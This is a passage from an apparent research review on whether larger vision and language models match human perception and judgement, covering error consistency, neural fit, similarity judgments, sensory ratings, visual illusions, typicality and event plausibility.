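where 1 is the best possible score. Neural fit levels off at 0.48, but the behavioural curve keeps rising towards a perfect match. It rises slowly, however. Ten times as much compute removes about 13% of the remaining behavioural gap, and halving the gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much. The perfect match is also an extrapolation, which Gokce and Schrimpf warn may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

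Extra data helped more than extra parameters. By one estimate, the overall match is best when the number of training images grows as C^0.7 and the number of parameters as C^0.3, where C is training compute.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the neural part of this work to eight datasets, including electrical recordings from monkeys and several kinds of human brain scan. Neural fit again rose with compute and then levelled off. The researchers fitted the curves to their controlled suite and checked them against released networks, including larger ones, which followed the same curves. More accurate networks had better neural fit on average. The gains were smaller among the most accurate networks, but the trend did not reverse. The study did not measure people's choices.

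| Study | Networks | Trend plotted against | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | 84 released | Accuracy | Image parts people use; quick animal judgments | Declines |
| Linsley and colleagues (2025) | Hundreds released | Accuracy | Monkey neurons; image parts people use | Best scores rise, then decline |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600 trained for the study | Compute, data, parameters | Monkey neurons; primates' confusions | Neural fit levels off; behaviour improves |
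| Gokce and colleagues | The same suite, plus released networks | Compute, data, parameters, accuracy | Monkey neurons; human brain activity | Levels off |

Some of the disagreement comes from which networks the studies compare. Released networks, unlike those in a controlled suite, may gain accuracy from a new training recipe, from images gathered elsewhere on the internet or from a shortcut, and any of these could change how they recognise objects.

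The studies also measure different things. A network can name an object correctly, and even confuse it with the same things people do, while relying on the background. Behavioural scores in Gokce and Schrimpf's suite closely tracked accuracy, as one would expect while networks are still learning to avoid errors that people rarely make. Neither scaling-law study compared networks with ClickMe maps, so neither contradicts the finding that more accurate networks rely on different parts of the image than people do.

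Both groups find that neural fit stops improving, but they disagree about whether it then falls. Linsley and colleagues looked mainly at the best networks' fit to IT cortex, while Gokce and colleagues averaged over several brain areas and datasets, which could hide a decline in one of them. The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for a plateau, since it depends on which networks and recordings a study includes.

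The results of studies of choices also depend on the images used. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) graded distorted photographs by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy, then compared people's errors with models' errors. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. But the ranking of the two main types of image-only network, convolutional networks and vision transformers, reversed between moderate and severe distortions, which an average over all the images would hide.

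### More accurate, less human?

The studies of neurons and ClickMe maps mostly predate the commercial models that can answer questions about images. In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi published a comparison that includes 23 such models, seven open models that produce text, and 15 image encoders, which turn a picture into a vector. They tested *Gestalt grouping*, the tendency to see parts as wholes, for example by joining similar marks into a group or recognising an object from its outline. They took all their human data from earlier studies.

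| Task | Test items | Human reference | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a black silhouette, from 16 options | 80 | Ten observers, 72% correct on average | 36–85% correct |
| Pick the odd one out of three colours | 120 | Choices derived from 20 people's judgments | 31–77% agreement |
| Count the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | People can separate about 6 to 12 | 0–93% correct |
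| Pick the odd one out of three objects | 500 | Most common choice, repeated 86% of the time | 30–56% agreement |

The silhouettes provide the clearest test because they have correct answers and a record of each observer's errors. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Error consistency between two observers averaged κ = 0.49, and only four models reached that level: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59), GPT-5.4 (0.54), GPT-5.5 (0.51) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.49). All four were also more accurate than the observers. The other 30 models that were more accurate had a median κ of 78% of the human average.

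Exceeding human accuracy lowers the highest κ a model can reach, but this does not explain most of the shortfall. The encoder SigLIP was right on 84% of silhouettes and had a κ of 0.37, while a model with that accuracy could reach about 0.66 with a person who is right 72% of the time. CLIP, an encoder also trained on images and captions, was right on 75% but had a higher κ, 0.45. LLaVA-1.5 was the most human-like of the open models that produce text, and it never reached human accuracy. The two lowest κ values, 0.17 and 0.19, came from encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

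These results show that an accurate model is not necessarily human-like, but they do not show that scale makes models less human-like. From the smallest product tier to the largest within one generation, κ rose from 0.29 to 0.40 to 0.47 for GPT-5 and from 0.32 to 0.34 to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5, and it stayed between 0.43 and 0.44 for Claude 4.5. It varied much more across successive versions of Claude Opus, from 0.43 for version 4.5 to 0.59, 0.33 and 0.39 for the next three. Those swings are more likely due to changes in training than to size.

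Chance may explain some of them too. Eighty images are far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend, and κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 between pairs of human observers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the average human pair, but its confidence interval includes that average.

Human-likeness on one task was also a poor predictor of human-likeness on another, with rank correlations between tasks ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2 was the best encoder for colours and CLIP was the best for objects, but neither stood out on the other task. In counting, no family of models showed the human pattern of failing at around 6 to 12 colours. Some failed at much lower numbers, and others counted well past that range.

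### A cheap fix

Wolff and colleagues (2026) made vision models more human-like without retraining them, by blurring the input images. They used a benchmark in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The images included sketches, silhouettes and photographs distorted in various ways.

The benchmark also measures *shape bias*. Its test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the share that match the shape. People score 0.96, while many networks follow texture much more often.

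| | Accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 78% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| The same network, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 75% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| The same network, images blurred | 72% | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| ViT-22B, with 22 billion parameters | 80% | 0.87 | 0.26 |

Blurring is a form of *low-pass filtering*, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. It closed more than half of the gap in error consistency and helped almost every network that Wolff and colleagues tried, but too much blur lowered error consistency again.

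Shrinking OpenCLIP's input to 64 × 64 pixels was enough for it to overtake Imagen, an image-generating model that had held the record for error consistency at 0.31. Imagen also shrinks its input to this size first, so the result undercuts some researchers' theory that learning to generate images had made its errors more human-like.

The network's weights did not change, so much of the measured gap must depend on its input. People who see a picture for 200 milliseconds take in little fine detail, partly because of the eye's optics and partly because of early visual processing. The blur that gave the highest error consistency closely matched measurements of human sensitivity to detail at that duration. When Wolff and colleagues searched for the best filter automatically, the result was again mostly low-pass. Without the blur, the network was therefore using information that people had barely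 seen, which would make it more accurate and less human-like.

This explanation has limits. Blurring removes texture, so it almost guarantees a higher shape bias, which is therefore weak evidence of how the network uses shape. Blurring also lowered accuracy to the human level, which by itself makes a higher κ possible. And it cannot remove a misleading background, since the ice is still visible in a blurred photo of a penguin. The ClickMe results probably need another explanation, such as the shortcuts that training rewards.

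### Training networks to use the same parts

Fel and colleagues tried to change those shortcuts with the *neural harmonizer*, a method that trains a network to classify images while relying on the parts that people consider important. For each training photograph that has a ClickMe map, it works as follows:

1. The network classifies the photograph, and the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels gives its attribution map.
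2. The harmonizer makes copies of this map and of the human map at several resolutions, so that the two can match in broad regions as well as in detail.
3. It rescales each copy to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sets the negative values to zero. This leaves the most important areas and removes differences in overall magnitude.
4. It measures the distance between the network's map and the human map at each resolution and adds the distances together.
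5. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this total along with the usual classification error.

In symbols, the training loss is

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σ θ²

where g is the network's map, φ is the human map, Pᵢ gives the copy at resolution i, z rescales it and ⁺ keeps the positive values. L_class is the classification error, and the last term discourages large weights θ. A higher λ₁ puts more emphasis on matching people. Photographs without a human map contribute only to the ordinary classification part of the loss.

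Harmonizing a vision transformer raised its match with ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. Because the harmonizer trains networks on the same kind of map that the test uses, the closer match alone could be superficial. But harmonized networks also became more human-like in the quick animal test, which was not part of their training. In the 2023 study of monkey neurons, six harmonized networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any ordinary network did. That is good evidence that the method changes which features a network uses.

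Whether harmonizing removes the trade-off at high accuracy is less clear. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 harmonized networks, with accuracies from 69% to 79% and matches with human maps from 45% to 75%. The best match, 74.5%, came from a small ConvNeXt with 75.8% accuracy. At that accuracy, harmonized networks are far more human-like than ordinary ones. Within the MaxViT architecture, increasing the emphasis on human maps tenfold raised the match from 45.3% to 59.0% but lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 78.1%, so a small trade-off remained.

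Training on brain data involves a similar trade-off. When Gokce and colleagues trained a small vision transformer both to classify images and to predict neural responses, its average neural fit rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

The most accurate ordinary network that Linsley and colleagues tested reached 89.6% on ImageNet, about 11 points above the best harmonized one. They did not harmonize networks trained on other image collections, because ClickMe has maps only for ImageNet. Fel and colleagues likewise left out CLIP because of the cost of training it, and suggest that a network of that scale may need many more human maps.

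## Do larger models judge similarity and sensory qualities as people do?

Two networks that both label penguins correctly can still differ on whether a penguin is more like a robin or a seal, a question with no agreed correct answer. Researchers have compared models with people on the similarity of objects and on sensory qualities such as pitch, colour and taste.

### Picking the odd one out

Much of this work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues showed online participants three of the photographs at a time and asked which was least like the other two. This task avoids rating scales, which different people use differently.

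Researchers read a network's choice from its representations. If the network turns photographs i and j into the vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

The network's odd one out is the photograph left over after the two most similar are paired. If the similarity is 0.8 for the dog and the cat, 0.3 for the cat and the hammer, and 0.2 for the dog and the hammer, the odd one out is the hammer. *Odd-one-out accuracy* is the share of human choices that the network matches.

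Random guessing matches 33% of people's choices. Even the best possible predictor would fall far short of 100%, because people disagree about sets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart's team collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and found that this limit, called the noise ceiling, was 67.2%.

### Data and training objective matter more than size

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, measured how often a wide range of vision models chose the same odd one out as people did. This agreement had almost no correlation with accuracy on ImageNet (r = 0.10). AlexNet, an early network with an ImageNet accuracy of 56.5%, matched 50.5% of human choices. NASNet-L, at 80.8% on ImageNet, matched 51.7%, and a large version of CLIP, at 83.9%, matched 46.7%.

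The number of parameters made no consistent difference either, but the training objective did. Odd-one-out accuracy varied substantially among networks that shared one architecture, ResNet-50, but had different objectives. Among networks that learned without labels, those trained to represent two views of one photograph similarly and different photographs differently were more human-like than those trained only to represent the two views similarly, although the second group did better on ImageNet. The findings also held for two smaller datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together.

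Two studies from 2026 also found little sign that model size matters. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 people which of two pairs was more alike. For pairs of images, four CLIP models in three sizes and one SigLIP model agreed with people between 58.5% and 63.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With about 1,000 judgments, each figure is uncertain by at least 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest effect of size.

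Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities between THINGS photographs in each of 162 models into 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models. Widely shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food, while most of the rarest ones made no sense to human raters. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76), but having more of them was unrelated to a model's number of parameters (r = 0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (ρ = −0.04). Vision models seem to converge on something that people share, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, but this study gives no evidence that size drives the convergence.

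### When better classifiers are worse judges

Similarity can also mean how alike two versions of the same picture look. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, 2022) used a dataset of people's judgments. Each person saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, perhaps one blurred and one with shifted colours, and chose the copy closer to the original. A network's choice is the copy whose representations, compared across several layers, are closer to the original's.

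A network's *perceptual score* is the average share of raters who agree with its choice, multiplied by 100. If four of five raters prefer the blurred copy, a network earns 0.8 for choosing it and 0.2 for choosing the other. People score 73.9, and a simulation in the paper implies that always choosing the majority's answer would score about 80. An untrained network already scores 64.3, so the useful range is narrow.

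| Network | ImageNet accuracy (64 × 64 images) | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 68.5 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 66.3% | 67.2 |
| ResNet-6, stopped early in training | roughly 20% | 69.6 |

Across 722 networks, the perceptual score rose with accuracy and then fell. The best scores came from networks that were only 20% to 40% accurate. ResNet-200, which has 200 layers, was 45 points more accurate than ResNet-3 but had about the same perceptual score.

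Smaller networks scored better, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the same rise and fall occurred while a single network was training, with its number of parameters fixed. ResNet-200 reached 69.5 within the first few epochs (passes through the training images) and ended at 67.6.

Kumar and colleagues tested several possible causes:

- **The way of comparing images.** Comparing whole images instead of matching positions raised the scores, but the decline remained.
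- **Insensitivity to distortion.** A good classifier should ignore blur, since a blurred dog is still a dog. But low-scoring networks were not consistently less sensitive to the distortions.
- **The choice of layers.** Deeper networks scored worse even at their best layer.
- **Too many fine categories.** Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 without closing it.
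- **Reliance on fine detail.** ResNet-6 relied on fine detail more than ResNet-200 did, yet had the higher score.

None of these explains the decline, which is also small. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B5 differ by 1.3 points, and both are more than 5 points below people.

### Fitting a network to human choices

A low odd-one-out accuracy might mean that a network lacks the information people use, or that it has the information but gives it too little weight. To find out, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a *linear transform*, a matrix W that stretches, shrinks and mixes the features in a network's vectors without retraining the network:

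1. Divide the objects into two groups, one for fitting and one for testing, and discard triplets that mix the groups.
2. Multiply each photograph's vector by W, and compute similarities from the new vectors: Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ).
3. Convert the similarities into probabilities. The probability that people will pair a and b, leaving c as the odd one out, is exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)].
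4. Adjust W to make the actual human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries in W to limit overfitting.
5. Measure odd-one-out accuracy on the test objects.

The transform raised the large CLIP model from 46.7% to 60.6%, and AlexNet from 50.5% to 53.8%. CLIP was less human-like than AlexNet before fitting but more human-like afterwards, so its representations must have contained information that the raw distances obscured. The transform also improved the match with people in the two picture-arranging datasets, which were not used to fit it.

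The fitted accuracies show how little size mattered within a family:

| Family | Training data | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | ImageNet | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet versions | Captioned images | 59.9% | 61.1% |

The CLIP models improve steadily with size, but by about one point in total. Models trained on captioned images, and one trained on three billion labelled photographs, all reached between 60% and 61.5%, even though the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that more data would close the remaining gap.

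High fitted accuracy shows that human-like similarities can be recovered from a network, but the network may not use them itself. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used simulated odd-one-out experiments to show that the model that best fits the choices after a flexible transform may not be the one that produced them.

Fitting a network to human similarity judgments can also damage it. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used 4.7 million human choices, but most triplets contain three unrelated objects. The choices therefore provide a lot of information about broad categories, such as animals and tools, and little about the difference between two breeds of dog. After an unrestricted transform, only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs kept their original nearest neighbour, and the network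 did worse on other tasks.

Their solution, the *gLocal transform*, minimises

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

where L_global is the error in predicting human choices and L_local penalises changes to which photographs lie near each other. The last term keeps W close to cI, a matrix that only rescales the vectors. This transform preserved 76.3% of nearest neighbours and was almost as human-like as the unrestricted one. It also improved the network's ability to learn new categories from a few examples and to spot images that did not belong with the rest.

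### From dog breeds to living things

A linear transform can only reweight what a network has already learned. Retraining the network directly on THINGS doesn't work well either, because a large model overfits the dataset's few thousand images and loses earlier skills (Lampinen and Greff, 2025, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*). Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, instead fitted a transform to one strong vision model and used the result as a teacher. The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices. It generated simulated human judgments for millions of triplets of ImageNet photographs, and the researchers trained other models, the students, to reproduce its probabilities. They called the method AligNet.

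The researchers collected new human choices at three levels to test the students. Coarse triplets contain objects from three broad categories, fine triplets contain three objects from the same category, and boundary triplets contain two objects from one category and a third from another.

| Triplets | Ordinary models | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
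| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Ordinary models were close to people at category boundaries and furthest from them on coarse triplets. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour. On coarse triplets, the student models agree with people more than people agree with each other, because the target is the majority's choice.

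Two commercial models of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were about as human-like as the better ordinary vision models, or slightly more so, but far less human-like than the AligNet students. Their much more extensive training, which included language, had not given them the broad human categories that models could learn from a relatively small set of human choices.

The students also became better at other tasks. When they learned from one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These students became both more human-like and more capable, much as moderately accurate networks did when trained with the neural harmonizer.

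### Colour, pitch and taste from text

Language models can learn about sensory qualities from what people write. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli were, based on text descriptions such as numerical colour codes. Each prompt included three example pairs with human ratings.

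| Quality | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The models even reproduced a subtle feature of human hearing: they rated notes an octave apart as more similar than notes slightly closer together.

GPT-4's match with human judgments was 0.14 to 0.16 higher than the average of the two older models for pitch, colour, taste and consonants, but it did not improve for loudness or timbre. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but it improved no more for colour than for pitch, so the gains probably came from better learning from text. In a separate test, the models named 330 colours. Their agreement with English speakers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.39 for GPT-3 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.59 for GPT-4.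 Two groups of people agreed with each other at about 0.73 to 0.75.

Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as on par with people for pitch and consonants, the two sets of ratings that were new and so could not have been in its training data. This overstates its performance on consonants, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.57. The split-half reliability of those ratings was 0.46. If that figure already includes the Spearman–Brown correction, the noise ceiling (the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach) is √0.46, or 0.68, and if it does not, the ceiling is higher.

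In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had GPT models rate how strongly 3,611 words evoke each of six senses, including awareness of the body's internal state. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave ratings closer to people's than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are probably much smaller, but no model matched people as closely as people matched one another. GPT-4o had no clear advantage over GPT-4, even though it handles sound and video as well as images.

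### Words that sound like what they mean

*Iconicity* is the degree to which a word's form resembles its meaning. On a scale from 1 to 7, people give "woof" an average of 6.8 and "how" an average of 1.3. In *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, Loakman, Li and Lin (2024) compared language models' ratings with people's ratings of up to 14,772 English words, and concluded that a model's grasp of iconicity depends heavily on its size.

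| Model | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 0.38 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 0.30 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.54 |

The figures support a weaker conclusion. The largest LLaMA-2 model did worse than the middle one, and Mistral matched the middle one with about half the parameters. The LLaMA-2 models were also base models answering a prompt, so the smallest may have done badly because it didn't follow the instructions rather than because it couldn't judge iconicity. Newer models were not always closer to human judgments either, since an earlier version of GPT-4 had reached 0.58 on the same 7,000 words.

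The same study tested whether models that accept images match invented words to pictures as people do. People tend to call spiky things "kiki" and round things "bouba", and to prefer "mil" for small things and "mal" for large ones. For spiky and round objects, the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA was slightly more human-like than the 7- and 13-billion versions, but many results were close to chance. For small and large objects, the 13-billion version did best in most conditions. All three tended to choose whichever word came first in the prompt, so any trend with model size is hard to trust.

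### Visual illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) argues that a model can be correct in calling the lines equal, because they are, or unequal, because they look that way to people. It also points out that knowing how things look to people helps a model work out which circle someone means by "the larger red circle" in an illusion.

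Famous illusions appear online with explanations, so a model may repeat the usual answer without using the picture. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes models that keep giving the standard answer even after someone edits the picture so that the sizes really differ.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate recall from the effect of the picture. He drew new versions of 25 illusions, along with versions with the misleading elements reversed or absent. He showed them to Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, from a smaller and a larger product tier, and tested each model with and without time to reason before answering. If a model's answer reverses when the misleading elements are reversed, the picture must be influencing it.

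| | Haiku | Haiku, reasoning | Sonnet | Sonnet, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers when told the truth, then asked how it looks | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Illusions where the picture influenced the answer, after being told the truth | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

Sonnet, the larger model, was more accurate about the physical facts and also gave more of the answers people typically give about appearances, so whether it looks more or less human-like depends on the question. But two models from one developer can't establish an effect of size, and Watanabe collected no human answers to the new drawings. He also notes that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures, which would mean they predict human perception without sharing it.

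For some figures, recall better explains the models' answers. The Kanizsa figure makes people see a triangle that isn't there, because notched discs seem to mark its corners. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the illusion, both models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

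## Do larger language models share people's sense of the typical and the plausible?

People mostly take for granted that robins are better examples of birds than penguins are, that bananas are yellow, and that nannies tutor boys more often than boys tutor nannies, and seldom say so in writing. A language model has to infer such judgments from what people do write, so it isn't obvious that more parameters and more text will help.

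### Robins and penguins

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published typicality ratings that researchers still use. She asked 209 native English speakers to rate 565 items in ten categories, including birds, tools and furniture, from 1 for the best examples of a category to 7 for the worst. Typicality also affects how people reason. They confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is one. They also more readily conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do.

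Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, turned these two effects into tests for language models released between 2018 and 2020. To test category membership, they gave a model the words "A robin is a" and recorded the log-probability of "bird". To test whether a model extends a property from one member to the whole category, they measured how probable "All birds can dax" was given "Robins can dax". They used invented words so that the model could not have learned the answer in training. On both tests, a model that shares people's sense of typicality should give higher values for robins than for penguins.

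In the property test, a model may repeat "can dax" only because it has just read the phrase. To correct for this, Misra and colleagues also measured the probability of the conclusion after a scrambled premise, and the probability of the same property for an unrelated category, such as fruits. These two measures together explained 43% of the variation in the scores, and the researchers removed their influence before comparing models with people.

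The rank correlations with Rosch's ratings were modest, from 0.24 to 0.41 for membership and from 0.27 to 0.45 for properties. Larger models matched people better on membership, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between parameter count and match when the ALBERT family is excluded. Size made almost no difference on the property test. Larger models linked robins with birds more as people do, but were no more likely to treat a robin as representative of birds.

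Even the gain on membership may partly come from simple word patterns. A baseline that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia matched people about as well as several of the smaller neural networks. But in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) found no correlation between an item's typicality and its frequency in the text BERT, one of the models, learned from. They also repeated the membership test on 50 variants of each model, each with a random tenth of its units switched off. The correlations were lower than in the intact models, so testing a single model can overstate the effect.

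### Typicality in newer models

Modern models are hundreds of times larger, but *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) found little improvement. The study compared more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters, with ratings collected by Rosch and others of how typical 1,049 items are of their categories. It measured how close a model's vector for "robin", for example, lies to its vector for "bird", rather than testing the model on sentences. The type of network mattered more than its size. Using vectors from the input layer, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the kind that now generate text, including the largest.

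This does not show that large models lack a sense of typicality. A word's input-layer vector is the same in every context, because the network has not yet processed any. Vectors from the deeper layers that best separated the categories matched people's ratings even less well, but raw distances can fail to reflect information that a model has, as they did in CLIP's judgments of pictures.

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used sets of three words to compare 32 models' internal vectors with their stated answers. Even small models' vectors matched human similarity judgments at a human level. The stated answers depended heavily on model size, and only the largest models' answers were as human-like as their vectors. In this study, size seems to have improved how models used their knowledge in answers more than it improved the knowledge itself.

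Newer models also do best where one answer comes to people's minds much more readily than others. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models could tell the example of an everyday category that Italian speakers named most readily from the one they named least readily. The accuracy of the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, was almost 20% higher for categories in which one example stood out than for those in which people's answers were more even.

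### The colour of a banana

"Green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", because people mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. A model that learned only which words occur together would get the typical colour wrong. Earlier studies found that small models did no better than word counts, and that increasing their size did not help.

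Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models on 521 objects for which people had judged how typical each of 11 colours was. They recorded the probability a model gave each colour after prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". Each prompt included either five solved examples or none. They then correlated these probabilities with people's judgments and with counts of phrases such as "green banana" in Google's collection of books.

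| Model | Parameters | With examples: people | With examples: word counts | No examples: people | No examples: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
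| PaLM | 62 billion | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

(OpenAI did not publish the GPT-3 sizes, so these are outside estimates.)

When models are given examples, their correlation with people keeps rising as they get larger, while their correlation with word counts from books levels off in GPT-3 and falls slightly in PaLM. The largest models are closer to people than to the books. On objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the largest GPT-3 model was right 82% of the time, compared with 44% for picking the colour with the highest word count. People are right about the colours of such objects, so a model that becomes more human-like on them also becomes more accurate.

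Without examples in the prompt, however, the correlation with word counts keeps rising with size, and even the largest models match the word counts from books more closely than they match people's judgments. Liu and colleagues base their conclusion about word counts mainly on the prompts with examples. Together, the two sets of results suggest that large models have learned typical colours but don't fully show it when the prompt has no examples. The word counts are also only a proxy for the models' training text, and they miss any passage that states a colour at greater length.

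### Why probability is not plausibility

Reporting bias also complicates tests of plausibility, since most of them use a sentence's probability to measure how plausible the event is. Sentence length and rare words also affect this probability, as does the way a model splits words into tokens (Kauf and colleagues, 2024). Replacing a word with a synonym that is 100 times less probable in that context lowers the log-probability by about 4.6, although the event is the same.

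Text also leaves out many plausible events, because some have never happened and others were never written about. A model can't reliably fill these gaps by swapping general terms for specific ones or the reverse, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) illustrates. It is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does, and plausible that a baby fits inside a shoebox but not that a person does.

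Pairs of closely matched sentences reduce these problems. "The laptop bought the teacher" has exactly the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop" but describes an impossible event. Swapping the nouns in "The nanny tutored the boy" makes the event unlikely rather than impossible.

### The impossible and the merely unlikely

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) used pairs of both kinds in *Event knowledge in large language models*. They counted how often the more plausible sentence got the higher score from a model, and how often it got the higher average rating from people.

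| | Parameters | Plausible over impossible | Plausible over unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 30 billion | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 95% | 74% |
| RoBERTa | about 350 million | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | about 340 million | 95% | 77% |

The models nearly matched people on impossible events but fell well short on unlikely ones. People scored perfectly on impossible events partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not clearly separate the possible from the impossible sentences. That exclusion has little effect on the comparison for unlikely events.

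Among seven models that process text only from left to right, as GPT-2 does, accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size but still lagged at 30 billion parameters, while even the smallest model did well on impossible events. Factors other than size also helped. BERT and RoBERTa, which use the words on both sides of a missing word, outperformed GPT-J with a small fraction of its parameters. In the 2024 study, the 7-billion-parameter base version of Mistral reached 82% on the unlikely pairs, close to the much larger MPT model, while the 7-billion version of MPT reached only 71%.

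That study also shows why prompted ratings can't simply replace probabilities. Mistral's instruction-tuned version did better with one prompt than with log-probabilities. Falcon and a smaller MPT, also with 7 billion parameters, performed at chance with every prompt that Kauf and colleagues (2024) tried. Their log-probabilities still favoured the plausible sentence far more often than chance, so their failure was in answering the question. If larger models follow instructions better, their prompted ratings could become more human-like with no change in their knowledge of events.

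Log-probabilities can fail too, when a misleading word fits the topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models on pairs such as these:

- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

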